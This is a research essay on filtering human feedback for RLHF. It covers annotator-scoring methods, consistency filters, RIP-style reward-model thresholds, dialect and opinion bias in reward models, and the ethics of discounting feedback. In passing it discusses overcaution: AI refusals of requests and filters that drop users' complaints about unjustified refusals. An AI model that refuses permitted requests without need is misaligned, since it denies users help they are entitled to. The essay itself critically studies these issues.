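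Little is known about what the large companies do now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In these documents, the companies mostly explain how annotators compare answers, with little about how they select and train annotators or filter the data. They disclose less in recent documents than in older ones.

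Smaller projects are more open. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, had two of its 29 professional annotators judge each prompt independently and required 90% agreement. They settled differences by the guidelines "rather than personal judgment", and the hardest cases went to the algorithm developers. This is sensible for checking facts, but on matters of taste it replaces the annotators' preferences with those of whoever wrote the guidelines.

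*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models, had three annotators with PhDs rank research reports. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion. The project discarded the items they still disagreed on, because each report might have had its own advantages, with no clear winner. Those disagreements were probably sincere, and the test can't measure how a reward model handles them.

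### Three ways to score an annotator

Once people are at work, a developer can compare their answers and remove the lowest scorers. The simplest of three common scores is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Full agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value. A filter averages each annotator's kappa with all the others, assuming that good annotators give similar labels.

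CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying their agreement with individual colleagues by their agreement with the combined answer to each item. Agreement with high-scoring colleagues counts for more. Since each score depends on the others, the program recalculates them until they settle. Disagreement counts for less on items that divide everyone, but an annotator who often disagrees with the rest still gets a low score.

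MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that every item has one true answer t. An annotator either tries, and gives that answer, or "spams", and answers from habit without regard to the item:

P(answer a) = θ × [1 if a = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

In MACE, an annotator's competence θ is the probability that they try, in which case they give the true answer. When they don't try, they give answer a with probability ξ(a). With two labels, an annotator who has a competence of 0.8 and picks each label equally often when not trying gives the true answer with probability 0.9. MACE has no answer key, so it estimates the true answers and everyone's competence together. It treats any answer that differs from the estimated truth as a result of not trying, so it has no category for sincere disagreement. It can recognize a fixed habit, however, because someone who says "safe" even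 about conversations that everybody else calls unsafe fits a competence of zero and a habit of always saying "safe".

In the invented example below, five annotators mark eight conversations as safe (S) or unsafe (U). The last two columns show each person's average agreement and average kappa with the other four.

| Annotator | Swearing | Ethnic jokes | Harmless | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
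| Sincere A | U U | S S S | S S S | 69% | 0.13 |
| Sincere B | U S | S S S | S S S | 72% | 0.04 |
| Sincere C | S U | U S S | S S S | 69% | 0.07 |
| Dissenter | S S | U U U | S S S | 53% | −0.13 |
| Always "safe" | S S | S S S | S S S | 75% | 0.00 |

The dissenter consistently labels ethnic jokes unsafe and swearing safe. A filter that removes the lowest scorer removes this person whether it uses raw agreement or kappa. The annotator who always answers "safe" has the highest raw agreement because that is the most common answer. Kappa corrects for this and gives that annotator exactly zero, which is still higher than the dissenter's score.

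MACE could also go wrong here. The person who always says "safe" looks perfectly competent because "safe" has a majority on all eight conversations. On three of them, the other four annotators were split two against two, so that person's vote created the majority.

### A test on known spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out how often this happens with real people, so they needed datasets that still contained the answers of annotators identified as spammers. They considered 22 datasets but could use only two, partly because other projects had lost the records of the people they removed.

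One dataset came from Aroyo and colleagues, in which 123 people rated all 350 conversations on a three-point scale and 19 counted as spammers. The other came from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which surveyed people doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey has 207 respondents, 40 of them spammers, and 16 questions with a seven-point scale.

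Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by each of the three scores, removed more and more people from the bottom, and compared the results with random removal. They first measured how many people each method correctly classified as spammers or sincere annotators. Removing nobody correctly classifies 85% of the people in the safety data and 81% in the survey, because those people are sincere. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a sincere person subtracts one, so a method beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

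In the survey, no method ever beat removing no one. At every cutoff, at least half of the people removed were sincere. In the safety data, kappa and MACE beat removing no one as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2 to 4%, which is two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing no one as it removed more annotators.

For each item, the team also compared the average label from the remaining annotators with the average from the known sincere ones. Every filter moved the average away from that of the sincere group once it removed more than about 5% of the annotators. That limit is about six people in the safety data, which had 19 spammers, and about ten in the survey, which had 40. A filter that stays within it therefore has to leave most spammers in.

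The filters reduced the variety of answers too, CrowdTruth most of all. The team measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of answers with each label. Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when they are evenly spread. It can describe the answers to one item or the answers of one person. In the example above, the annotator who always says "safe" has an entropy of 0 and the dissenter has 0.95, close to the maximum of 1 for two labels.

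Most of the real spammers had ordinary entropy and ordinary scores, so their ratings didn't distinguish them from sincere annotators. Those who did stand out had unusually low entropy, meaning their answers were less random than sincere people's. This matters because, in tests with artificial spammers, MACE, kappa and CrowdTruth all worked well against those who clicked at random, but kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets against those who always gave the most common answer. MACE caught all of these spammers in the safety data but did no better than the other two methods in the survey, where, as in the example, the same answer was the most common for most questions.

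Spammers appear less random in the safety data partly because Aroyo and colleagues flagged people for working suspiciously fast or for giving every conversation the same label. A slow annotator who clicked at random could have been counted as sincere. The survey avoids this problem because Huang, Fleisig and Klein identified spam by reading the respondents' written answers, but its low-entropy spammers are harder to distinguish. Neither dataset contains preference pairs. The 5% limit is therefore best read as a warning against heavy filtering, and the right share for another workforce could be higher or lower.

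Fleisig and colleagues suggest using other evidence as well, such as working time and test questions with known answers. But respondents to the Mechanical Turk survey said that when a task sets a minimum time, they often do something else until it has passed.

They also worried about their approval rates, because many employers accept only workers whose past work was almost always approved. Workers who expect to have their answers rejected for disagreeing have good reason to guess the most common answer. A filter based on agreement may therefore push sincere workers to guess, which it fails to detect.

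### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that even sincere annotators often have no opinion to preserve. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no settled view and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative.

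Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and recommend excluding or down-weighting them. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as a high score from someone who didn't read the answer. For both, they would mainly improve the questions. They would keep genuine preferences, including unpopular ones, so their proposal would penalize a consistent dissenter less than the three scores do.

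In PRISM, the international preference dataset, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, using their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. On that basis, they classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes.

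In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

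People are also inconsistent when they choose between two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The project then tested its models only on the stronger preferences.

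Slight preferences still carry information. Suppose a person leans towards one answer and picks it with probability q each time, independently. The chance of making the same choice twice is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 58.6% when q is about 71%. For the stronger preferences, q is about 85%. A large number of slight preferences would therefore show fairly well which answer people lean towards, even though each one is unreliable. This is an argument for giving them less weight instead of dropping them, although the 58.6% comes from only about 29 comparisons.

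### What the consistency filter measured

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of the requests and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. Nobody in that experiment rated the same request twice, so the team needed an indirect measure. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and a label counted only if all three agreed. For every annotator and every theme with at least five requests, the team then calculated

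inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance in random groups of the same size

The random groups come from the same annotator's ratings, so the ratio accounts for some annotators using more of the scale than others. A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme vary about as much as their ratings of random requests.

The measure partly favors people who judge by topic, because requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues had built their set to range from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose two annotators' ratings both have a variance of 900 in random groups. One rates five requests about self-harm 90, 95, 90, 100 and 95, which gives a variance of 14 and a ratio of about 0.02. The other distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions and rates the same five 10, 30, 50, 80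 and 95, which gives a variance of 976 and a ratio of about 1.1. The second annotator looks inconsistent but may have read more closely.

This could help explain the most important result, which is that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. The correlation between the ratio and a person's mean rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the data too permissive. Another possible explanation is that people who regard whole topics as dangerous get low ratios because of that view.

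The two headline figures overstate the filter's effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by half that, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the team repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. If the simulation included all 150 requests, the consistent half alone changed 11.3% of verdicts, and the 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two results.

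Even 11.3% is a lot for one filtering step. But most of the requests were borderline by design, so removing a random half of the annotators would probably have changed some verdicts too. The filter also removed half the workforce, ten times the share at which Fleisig and colleagues saw averages begin to drift. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

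A direct test of consistency would repeat some questions. The team recommends repeating 15 to 20 items for each annotator, with at least 20 others in between, and estimates that this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. This test is fairer to dissenters, who only have to agree with their own earlier answers, but it is rather imprecise for judging individuals. An annotator who repeats 68% of their choices in the long run has about a 7% chance of matching on 10 or fewer out of 20, which would look like random guessing. The test also fails to catch annotators who always answer "safe", because they get a perfect score.

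### Whether the losses fall evenly

If some groups were much more inconsistent than others, a consistency filter would remove their preferences along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 97 annotators and found that race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion explained very little of the inconsistency ratio. The theme of a request mattered more than who was rating it. With so few people, the researchers could have missed modest differences between groups. Their model also did not account for how well the annotators read English, which could matter in a more international workforce.

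A filter can treat demographic groups equally and still be biased against an opinion. Given the correlation of −0.65, a filter on the inconsistency ratio would remove mostly lenient annotators, even if it removed the same share of women and men or of conservatives and liberals. A developer who compared only the pass rates of demographic groups would miss this bias. If the same developer had also hired annotators for their agreement with safety experts as strict as Google's, both steps would push the model towards treating more requests as harmful.

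The removals by Aroyo and colleagues were less even across groups. Judging by their figures from before and after the quality check, they dropped 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black annotators and none of the 22 Latino ones. A gender gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, but comparing gender, race and age makes it more likely that at least one such gap will appear by chance. The figures can't show whether the men were more careless or whether the criteria removed some sincere men who worked fast.

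### Separating spam from group disagreement

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one assumption in MACE. Its model estimates a true answer to each item for each group of annotators, instead of one for everyone, and assumes that annotators who try will give their own group's answer. If several annotators from one group call ethnic jokes unsafe, the model can treat "unsafe" as that group's answer and still rate them as competent.

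The team tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five ratings for each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed on more items, MACE and four other standard methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulated annotators fit NUTMEG's assumptions exactly. Everyone in a group held the same opinion, and spammers answered at random, which is the easiest kind of spam to detect.

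On real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes, MACE labels or the unfiltered ratings, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. After reading the examples, Ivey and colleagues concluded that annotators disagreed mostly as individuals, for instance over whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word is offensive. Dividing annotators by age or race doesn't capture that kind of disagreement, and a person who differs from their own group still looks like a spammer.

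The model also needs enough ratings from every group. When a group made up 30% of the annotators, five ratings per item were enough to recover its view with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, reaching the same accuracy took more than 15, mainly because small groups are often missing from an item's ratings. With five randomly assigned annotators, about 59% of items get no rating from a group with a 10% share, compared with about 17% for a group with a 30% share. Deliberately assigning annotators from small groups fixes this more cheaply than buying more ratings for every item. Projects that pay for only one judgment per preference pair can't use this approach or any of the three scores, because they have no ratings to compare.

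Finally, the developer has to know who belongs to which group, and annotators may not want to say. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 52% of respondents said that questions about age cause them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. Ivey and colleagues mention, but did not test, grouping people by how they rate instead. That would avoid the personal questions, but annotators who always say "safe" also rate alike, so the developer could easily mistake them for a group with its own opinion.

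## Scoring feedback with a reward model

Besides comparing people with one another, a developer can compare their feedback with a reward model's scores, which works even when only one person has seen an answer. Jin and colleagues did this in the last step of their pipeline, and their ablation suggests that most of their improvement depended on it. They took three of their four scoring rules from Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which Yu, Yuan and colleagues presented in *R.I.P* (2025).

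### How RIP finds bad prompts

RIP judges a prompt by the answers it gets. Yu and colleagues expected an unclear or contradictory prompt to produce poor answers. They also expected the answers to vary widely in quality, because the model has to guess what the user wants and only sometimes guesses right. The method has four steps:

1. A chat model writes 64 answers to the prompt.
2. A reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
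3. The filter measures the rejected answer's length, the rejected answer's score, and the gap between the two scores.
4. If the rejected answer is too short or scores too low, or if the gap is too large, the filter drops the prompt and both answers.

Yu and colleagues tried several cutoffs and got the best results by setting all three at the median. Of 20,000 WildChat prompts, 4,538 (23%) passed all three tests. If the tests were independent, only 12.5% would have passed, so prompts that fail one test tend to fail the others.

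A small Llama model trained on the surviving prompts won 57.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 48.4% when it was trained on all 20,000. To check whether the prompts were at fault, the team kept all of them and replaced the worst answer in each pair with a somewhat better one. The win rate stayed about the same, at 48.2%. Having a much larger model rate the prompts directly didn't help either (47.4% at best). So the answers seem to contain information about a prompt that is hard to get from its wording.

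These results are good evidence that RIP selects useful training material for difficult, self-contained requests, which make up most of such tests. They provide little evidence about people who write vague or casual prompts. Yu and colleagues also had a model write new prompts that imitated the ones RIP kept. Training on these raised the AlpacaEval 2 result further, to 60.2%. Real users' prompts still had some value that the imitations lacked, as training on them gave a higher score on WildBench, a test built from hard WildChat requests (45.6 compared with 42.5).

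### The thresholds and what they remove

Jin and colleagues kept the length cutoff from RIP but set new values for the other two because their reward model used a different scale. They kept a pair only if the rejected answer had a length of at least 1,878, scored at least −1, and scored no more than 1 point below the chosen answer. Neither team states the unit of length, but it is almost certainly characters, because Yu and colleagues list an average length of 2,184 for the Llama model's ordinary answers on AlpacaEval 2. In English, 1,878 characters is about 300 words.

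| Rule | Reason for it | What it is meant to remove | What else it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer has at least 1,878 characters | Unclear prompts tend to get short, uninformative answers | A fragment of a story with no instruction | Requests for brief answers; complaints about refusals |
| Rejected answer scores at least −1 | Even the worse answer should meet a minimum standard | Nonsense and obscure requests | Clear requests that the model handles badly |
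| Scores differ by at most 1 | Prompts with several possible readings get uneven answers | "Improve this code", with no stated goal | Complaints that lead to a large improvement |

The length rule does not distinguish answers that are short because the prompt was unclear from answers that are short because the user wanted them short. The largest groups of prompts that Yu and colleagues found it removing include 804 film-script fragments with no instruction, which fit their hypothesis well, and 646 requests for a chat reply that is "VERY SHORT, CONCISE & CLEAR". The chat requests are clear, and the team gives a different reason for dropping them: short conversational replies may be too generic to teach the model much. All 646 follow the same format, so they may come from a script, and template removal could have dealt with them. But the length rule would also remove a single request from a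 person who wanted a one-sentence answer.

The minimum length for rejected answers also affects some complaints more than others. If a user complains that an answer is too short, the pair will probably fail, while a complaint that an answer is too long will pass this rule. A reasonable complaint about an unjustified refusal can also be removed, because the refusal may be only a sentence or two. Yu and colleagues count the removal of refused requests as a benefit. GPT-4 had declined 12.3% of their unfiltered prompts at least once in three attempts, and RIP removed all of these prompts. This may make the training data safer, but it also removes the feedback a developer would need to learn which refusals were unnecessary.

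A fixed minimum score can be stricter for some kinds of request than for others, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to every answer to one prompt would leave the training result unchanged, so nothing in this training makes a score of −1 on a poem mean the same as −1 on a tax question. The scores still carry some information across prompts. When Yu and colleagues filtered on the rejected answer's score alone, the share of prompts that GPT-4 rated low quality fell from 31.6% to 7.9%.

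The limit on the gap has the best support in RIP's original setting. When Yu and colleagues trained only on the half of the prompts with the largest gaps, the model did worse than with no filter. But they acknowledge that prompts with large gaps "are not necessarily low-quality". Many were short technical requests, such as "alignment in excel vb.net", that a person might well type in the middle of a task.

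The gap measures something different when Jin and colleagues apply the rule to rewrites. In RIP, it is the difference in score between the best and worst of 64 attempts at the same prompt, so it reflects how much the answers vary. A complaint-guided pair compares the original answer with a version that takes the complaint into account, so a large gap may only mean that the complaint was very useful. If a user points out that the model has answered the wrong question, and the rewrite answers the right one, the score could easily rise by more than 1 point, and the filter would drop the pair.

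### When the reward model overrules the user

Jin and colleagues' fourth rule, which discards rewrites that score below the original, isn't part of RIP. They added it "to avoid harmful follow-ups". Suppose the original answer scores 0.4 and passes the length rule. The outcome then depends on the rewrite:

- If the rewrite scores 0.1, the filter drops the pair, because the reward model rates the user's correction as a change for the worse.
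- If it scores 1.0, the filter keeps the pair.
- If it scores 1.9, the filter drops the pair, because the gap is 1.5.

If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the filter keeps only complaints for which the reward model gives the rewrite a 50% to 73% chance of being preferred. It removes complaints when the rewrite scores lower than the original, and also when the rewrite scores much higher.

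Some check on rewrites is reasonable, since either the user's complaint or Llama's response to it may be bad. The instructions for rewriting already told Llama to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", but a later check can catch bad rewrites that the instructions didn't prevent.

But the same rule can also remove feedback that reflects a user's taste. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which reward models had learned to associate length with quality and to penalize expressions of uncertainty. A user who asks for a shorter or more cautious answer may therefore get one that the reward model scores lower than the original. Many WildChat users favor concise answers, so such requests are not unusual.

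Whether a developer should side with the reward model depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the reward model gives the rewrite a 30% chance of being the better answer, and users' complaints point to the better answer 80% of the time. If the two make independent errors, Bayes' rule combines them as follows:

P(rewrite is better) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The rewrite is probably better, but the filter would drop it because it uses only the reward model's scores. When complaints are this reliable, the developer should drop a rewrite only if the reward model assigns it less than a 20% chance of being better than the original, which means a score more than about 1.4 points lower.

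If only 60% of complaints are right, however, the result is 0.39, and the filter should drop the pair. The lower figure may be closer to the truth for Jin and colleagues' data, because their users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers and never saw Llama's. A company that trains on complaints about its own model's answers has less reason to overrule its users.

### Earlier preferences as the judge of later ones

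A reward model learns from the preferences of people who gave feedback earlier. Using it as a filter is therefore circular, because the developer judges new feedback by how well it fits those earlier preferences. This does the most damage when later users want something different, since the filter is more likely to reject their feedback as noise even though it could correct the model. Feedback from users who agree with earlier ones gets through, but it teaches the model little.

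The problem can also grow over time if the developer trains the next reward model on the surviving pairs. Those pairs include fewer examples of the unusual preferences, so the new model may reject them more often. Jin and colleagues did not do this, so their experiments can't show how quickly the problem would grow.

RIP's experiments are partly circular too. The reward model that scored the answers also scored the trained models on a validation set, and Yu and colleagues used these scores to compare individual filters. Their main results are more independent, since other models judged the final tests. RIP also raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 25.2% to 34.6% with a dataset in which human annotators had scored the answers. But the best version for that dataset used only the length rule, so the gain supports a length cutoff more than filtering by reward scores.

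A developer can reduce the circularity by comparing the reward model's scores with feedback from new users. If the scores conflict with a group's choices unusually often, someone can read a sample of the disputed pairs and decide whether the choices or the scores were better. Without this review, the developer can't tell a change in what people want from an increase in bad feedback.

Jin and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing the reward model the user's persona, which seems to have helped somewhat. In the version of their method that ranks 64 answers, using personas raised the win rate for matching users' tastes from 52.7% to 61.0%. Llama also saw the persona when writing the answers, so the reward model may not account for all of the gain.

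Other evidence suggests that describing a person to a reward model can have little effect. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put a short description of a demographic group before survey questions and tested whether the models' scores moved towards that group's real answers. Three ways of wording the description had only small effects (between 0.06 and 0.15 on a standardized scale), and most models matched the groups better without any description. The experiment used older reward models, and "I was born as a female" tells a model much less about a person's preferences than "prefers short answers". It therefore doesn't prove that personas fail, but it is a reason to test whether they work.

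Developers could run such a test before they filter anything. In one design, *RMGAP* (2026), each item has four answers in different styles and twelve prompts, with three phrasings for each style. A reward model that responds properly to stated preferences should score a different answer highest when the requested style changes, but not when only the phrasing does. *RMGAP* also filtered its own prompts, removing 1,276 of the 5,551 candidates because they contained explicit persona instructions or weren't in English.

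Even if a reward model used personas perfectly, two problems would remain. The persona summarizes past conversations in at most five points, so it may not include a preference that the user has just expressed for the first time. The length rule ignores the persona, so a user known to want brief answers still loses every pair in which the rejected answer is brief. A reward model also can't apply a persona well unless it can judge the conversation. Jin and colleagues used Nexusflow's *Athene-RM-8B*, whose Hugging Face page lists English as its language. If they had kept Spanish conversations, the model might have judged them poorly, with or without personas.

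### Whose language and opinions score well

If reward models favor certain people's language or opinions, a filter that relies on the models' scores could pass on that bias. Three studies have looked for such biases, two using African American English and one using answers to opinion surveys.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on two versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which every prompt has a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions and used software to convert the remaining 1,843 prompts and their answers into African American English. The software changes grammar and spelling by fixed rules, which speakers of the dialect had checked. A model was accurate when it gave the better answer the higher score. Average accuracy was 4 percentage points lower in African American English than in the original version. It fell for every model, by 1 to 7 points,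 and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

In one example, a request for help interpreting a blood test, one model favored a cautious answer that recommended a doctor when the text was in mainstream English, but an enthusiastic offer to read the results when it was in African American English. Average accuracy across the 17 models fell from about 78% in mainstream English to 74% in African American English. If the models made errors at the same rates when checking rewrites, they would wrongly reject about 22% of good rewrites in mainstream English and 26% in African American English.

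This problem would probably be milder for a filter on chat feedback. Mire and colleagues converted the answers as well as the prompts, but in Jin and colleagues' pipeline, Llama writes both answers, usually in standard English, and only the user's messages are in the user's dialect.

When Mire and colleagues compared the scores directly, all 17 models scored answers that software had converted to African American English lower than the originals, even when the prompt was also in African American English. Awkward text may explain part of the gap, since speakers had rated some of the software's output as only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5). On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets and their translations, nine models scored the African American English version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. But those texts had no prompts,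 which is unusual for a reward model, so neither comparison is conclusive.

It's also unclear whether a reward model should favor answers in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Lower scores for such answers could match what many users want, but lower accuracy at telling good answers from bad ones is harder to defend.

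Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, isolated the effect of the user's dialect by keeping the answer the same. Ten newer reward models scored correct answers to reasoning problems twice, once with the question in standard American English and once in African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. Average scores were 0.43 points higher with standard English for algorithm questions, and slightly higher with African American English for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). Mathematics questions showed no clear difference.

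The direction of the bias also changed with training. One family's 8-billion-parameter model scored standard English 0.41 points higher than African American English in its base version, but 0.19 points lower after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The models also gave higher scores to isolated words found only in dialect texts than to those found only in standard English. The bias therefore doesn't come simply from low scores for dialect words, and a developer can't correct it by adding a fixed number of points to scores.

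This kind of bias affects the scoring rules differently. If a user's dialect lowers the scores of both answers by 0.4 points, the gap between them stays the same, so comparing the original with the rewrite gives the same result. But an original answer that would have scored −0.8 now scores −1.2, below the minimum of −1. The minimum-score rule is therefore the most sensitive to the differences that Elle measured, while the comparison is more sensitive to the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found.

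The third study, *Reward Model Perspectives*, concerns opinions instead of language. Elle took 493 questions from American opinion surveys and had seven reward models score every possible answer, then turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed widely in how closely they matched people overall, but when the groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order tended to be similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked fairly high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

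The models agreed more about some groups than others. The rank correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for levels of education, so the result for less educated people is less certain than the overall figure suggests. The way scores are converted to percentages may also explain the results. If a model gives similar scores to all the answers, the conversion spreads the percentages almost evenly, and a group whose members disagree with one another will look well matched even if the model doesn't favor its opinions. Elle didn't test this possibility. Most of the data are from 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

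Reward models' biases depend on the model, the task and whether one measures language or opinion. Models that are less accurate in African American English can still give it higher scores on some tasks, and the older models best matched the opinions of people with little formal education. These results don't support the claim that reward models simply reflect the preferences of educated, well-off people. The three studies give reasons to expect that a feedback filter would remove more feedback from some groups than from others. But none of them tested such a filter or counted whose feedback it would remove, so they don't show how large the differences would be or which groups would lose more.

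### How small differences in score affect pass rates

A small average difference between groups can matter a lot if the threshold is strict. Suppose that the scores of two groups follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and that group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations below group A's. The share of group B that passes is

pass rate of B = 1 − Φ(z + 0.3)

where z is the threshold, in standard deviations above group A's average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

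| Threshold | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (z = −1.28) | 90% | 84% | 1.1 |
| Middling (z = 0) | 50% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Strict (z = 1.28) | 10% | 5.7% | 1.8 |

The difference between the groups is the same in every row. A lenient threshold that removes only the worst feedback leaves their shares almost unchanged, but a strict one that keeps only the best tenth of group A's feedback nearly halves group B's share relative to group A's. Developers with plenty of data will probably be tempted to use strict thresholds, because they can discard most of it and still have enough.

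Several rules together can have a similar effect. If group B averages 0.3 standard deviations worse than group A on each of three independent tests, each with its cutoff at group A's median, then 12.5% of group A and 5.6% of group B pass all three, a ratio of 2.2. RIP's tests overlap, so the ratio for a filter like it would fall between 1.3 and 2.2.

The gap of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the published effect sizes can't be used directly in the formula. Elle found effects of at most 0.25 for whole tasks, but these are the average difference between paired texts divided by the standard deviation of those differences, which is usually smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores of paired texts have a correlation of 0.9, an effect of 0.25 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.11 standard deviations. The pass rates would then be 50% and 46% at the middling threshold,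 and 10% and 8.2% at the strict one.

Even a gap of that size could remove thousands of people's feedback from a large dataset. It could also go unnoticed, because the direction of the bias changes with the task. A filter might remove too much feedback from speakers of African American English on algorithm tasks and too little on planning tasks, so the group's overall pass rate would look normal.

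## What justifies discounting someone's feedback

A filter can remove more of one group's feedback than another's without wronging anyone, as when it removes most of what spammers submit. Whether a removal is justified depends on what the feedback is for. A developer can treat feedback as evidence about which answers are good, or as a way of giving people a say in how a widely used system behaves.

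### Feedback as evidence and feedback as a say

If feedback is evidence, a developer can treat a vote much as a scientist treats an instrument reading. Nobody owes a broken thermometer an explanation. But a weak source usually deserves a low weight, not a weight of zero. Suppose that each person picks the better of two answers with probability p, independently of the others. The voting rule that is most likely to find the better answer gives each vote the weight

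w = ln(p / (1 − p))

If votes are weighted by the natural log of the odds that the voter is right, someone who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses gets zero. Four people who are each right 60% of the time therefore outweigh one who is right 80% of the time, if the four agree. Under this formula, unreliability alone justifies dropping votes only when they are no better than coin flips. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions weighted majority rules as one way to count experienced evaluators more.

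The formula assumes that one answer really is better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates evidence about facts, such as whether a drug dose is correct, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. If a developer wants to know what people prefer, removing sincere dissenters distorts the result, much as excluding one party's supporters would distort a poll.

The other view, which Coyne calls "authority", is that people's judgments count because they represent the population the system affects, whether or not they are likely to be right. Conitzer and colleagues start from a similar idea, that a developer should ideally consider the preferences of everyone affected. On this view, excluding someone requires a justification that person could accept.

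However, keeping all feedback wouldn't be enough to give the public a say. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. WildChat's volunteers meet neither condition. A filter can make the group even less representative, but it would be unrepresentative without one.

### How one filter can pass and fail

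If English speakers' votes predicted Spanish speakers' choices perfectly, an English-only filter would lose no evidence. But Spanish speakers would have no influence on a system they use, and the system would suit them only as long as their tastes matched those of English speakers.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill raised a similar worry about people without a vote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that rulers must consider voters' wishes but can choose whether to consider everyone else's, and are usually too busy to do so.

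A rule can also be fair but produce poor evidence. If every user gets one equal vote on the correct dose of a medicine, nobody is left out, but a pharmacist's vote counts no more than a guess.

Some developers use annotators to apply the developers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, rather than to gather independent evidence or public input. Coyne calls this approach "extension" and quotes OpenAI's researchers as writing of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences". Under this approach, it makes sense to remove annotators who disagree with the developers. But a developer who selects annotators this way can't honestly present the result as what the public wants. Coyne warns that such a claim can make the public seem partly responsible for harm when the developer kept control.

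### Bots, insincerity and carelessness

The least controversial reason to exclude feedback is that its source isn't a person. This reason doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, and it is valid on both views, because a script has no preferences to report and no claim to a say. However, the usual rules rely on signs of automation such as high volume, repeated wording and shared addresses, which many people's feedback also shows.

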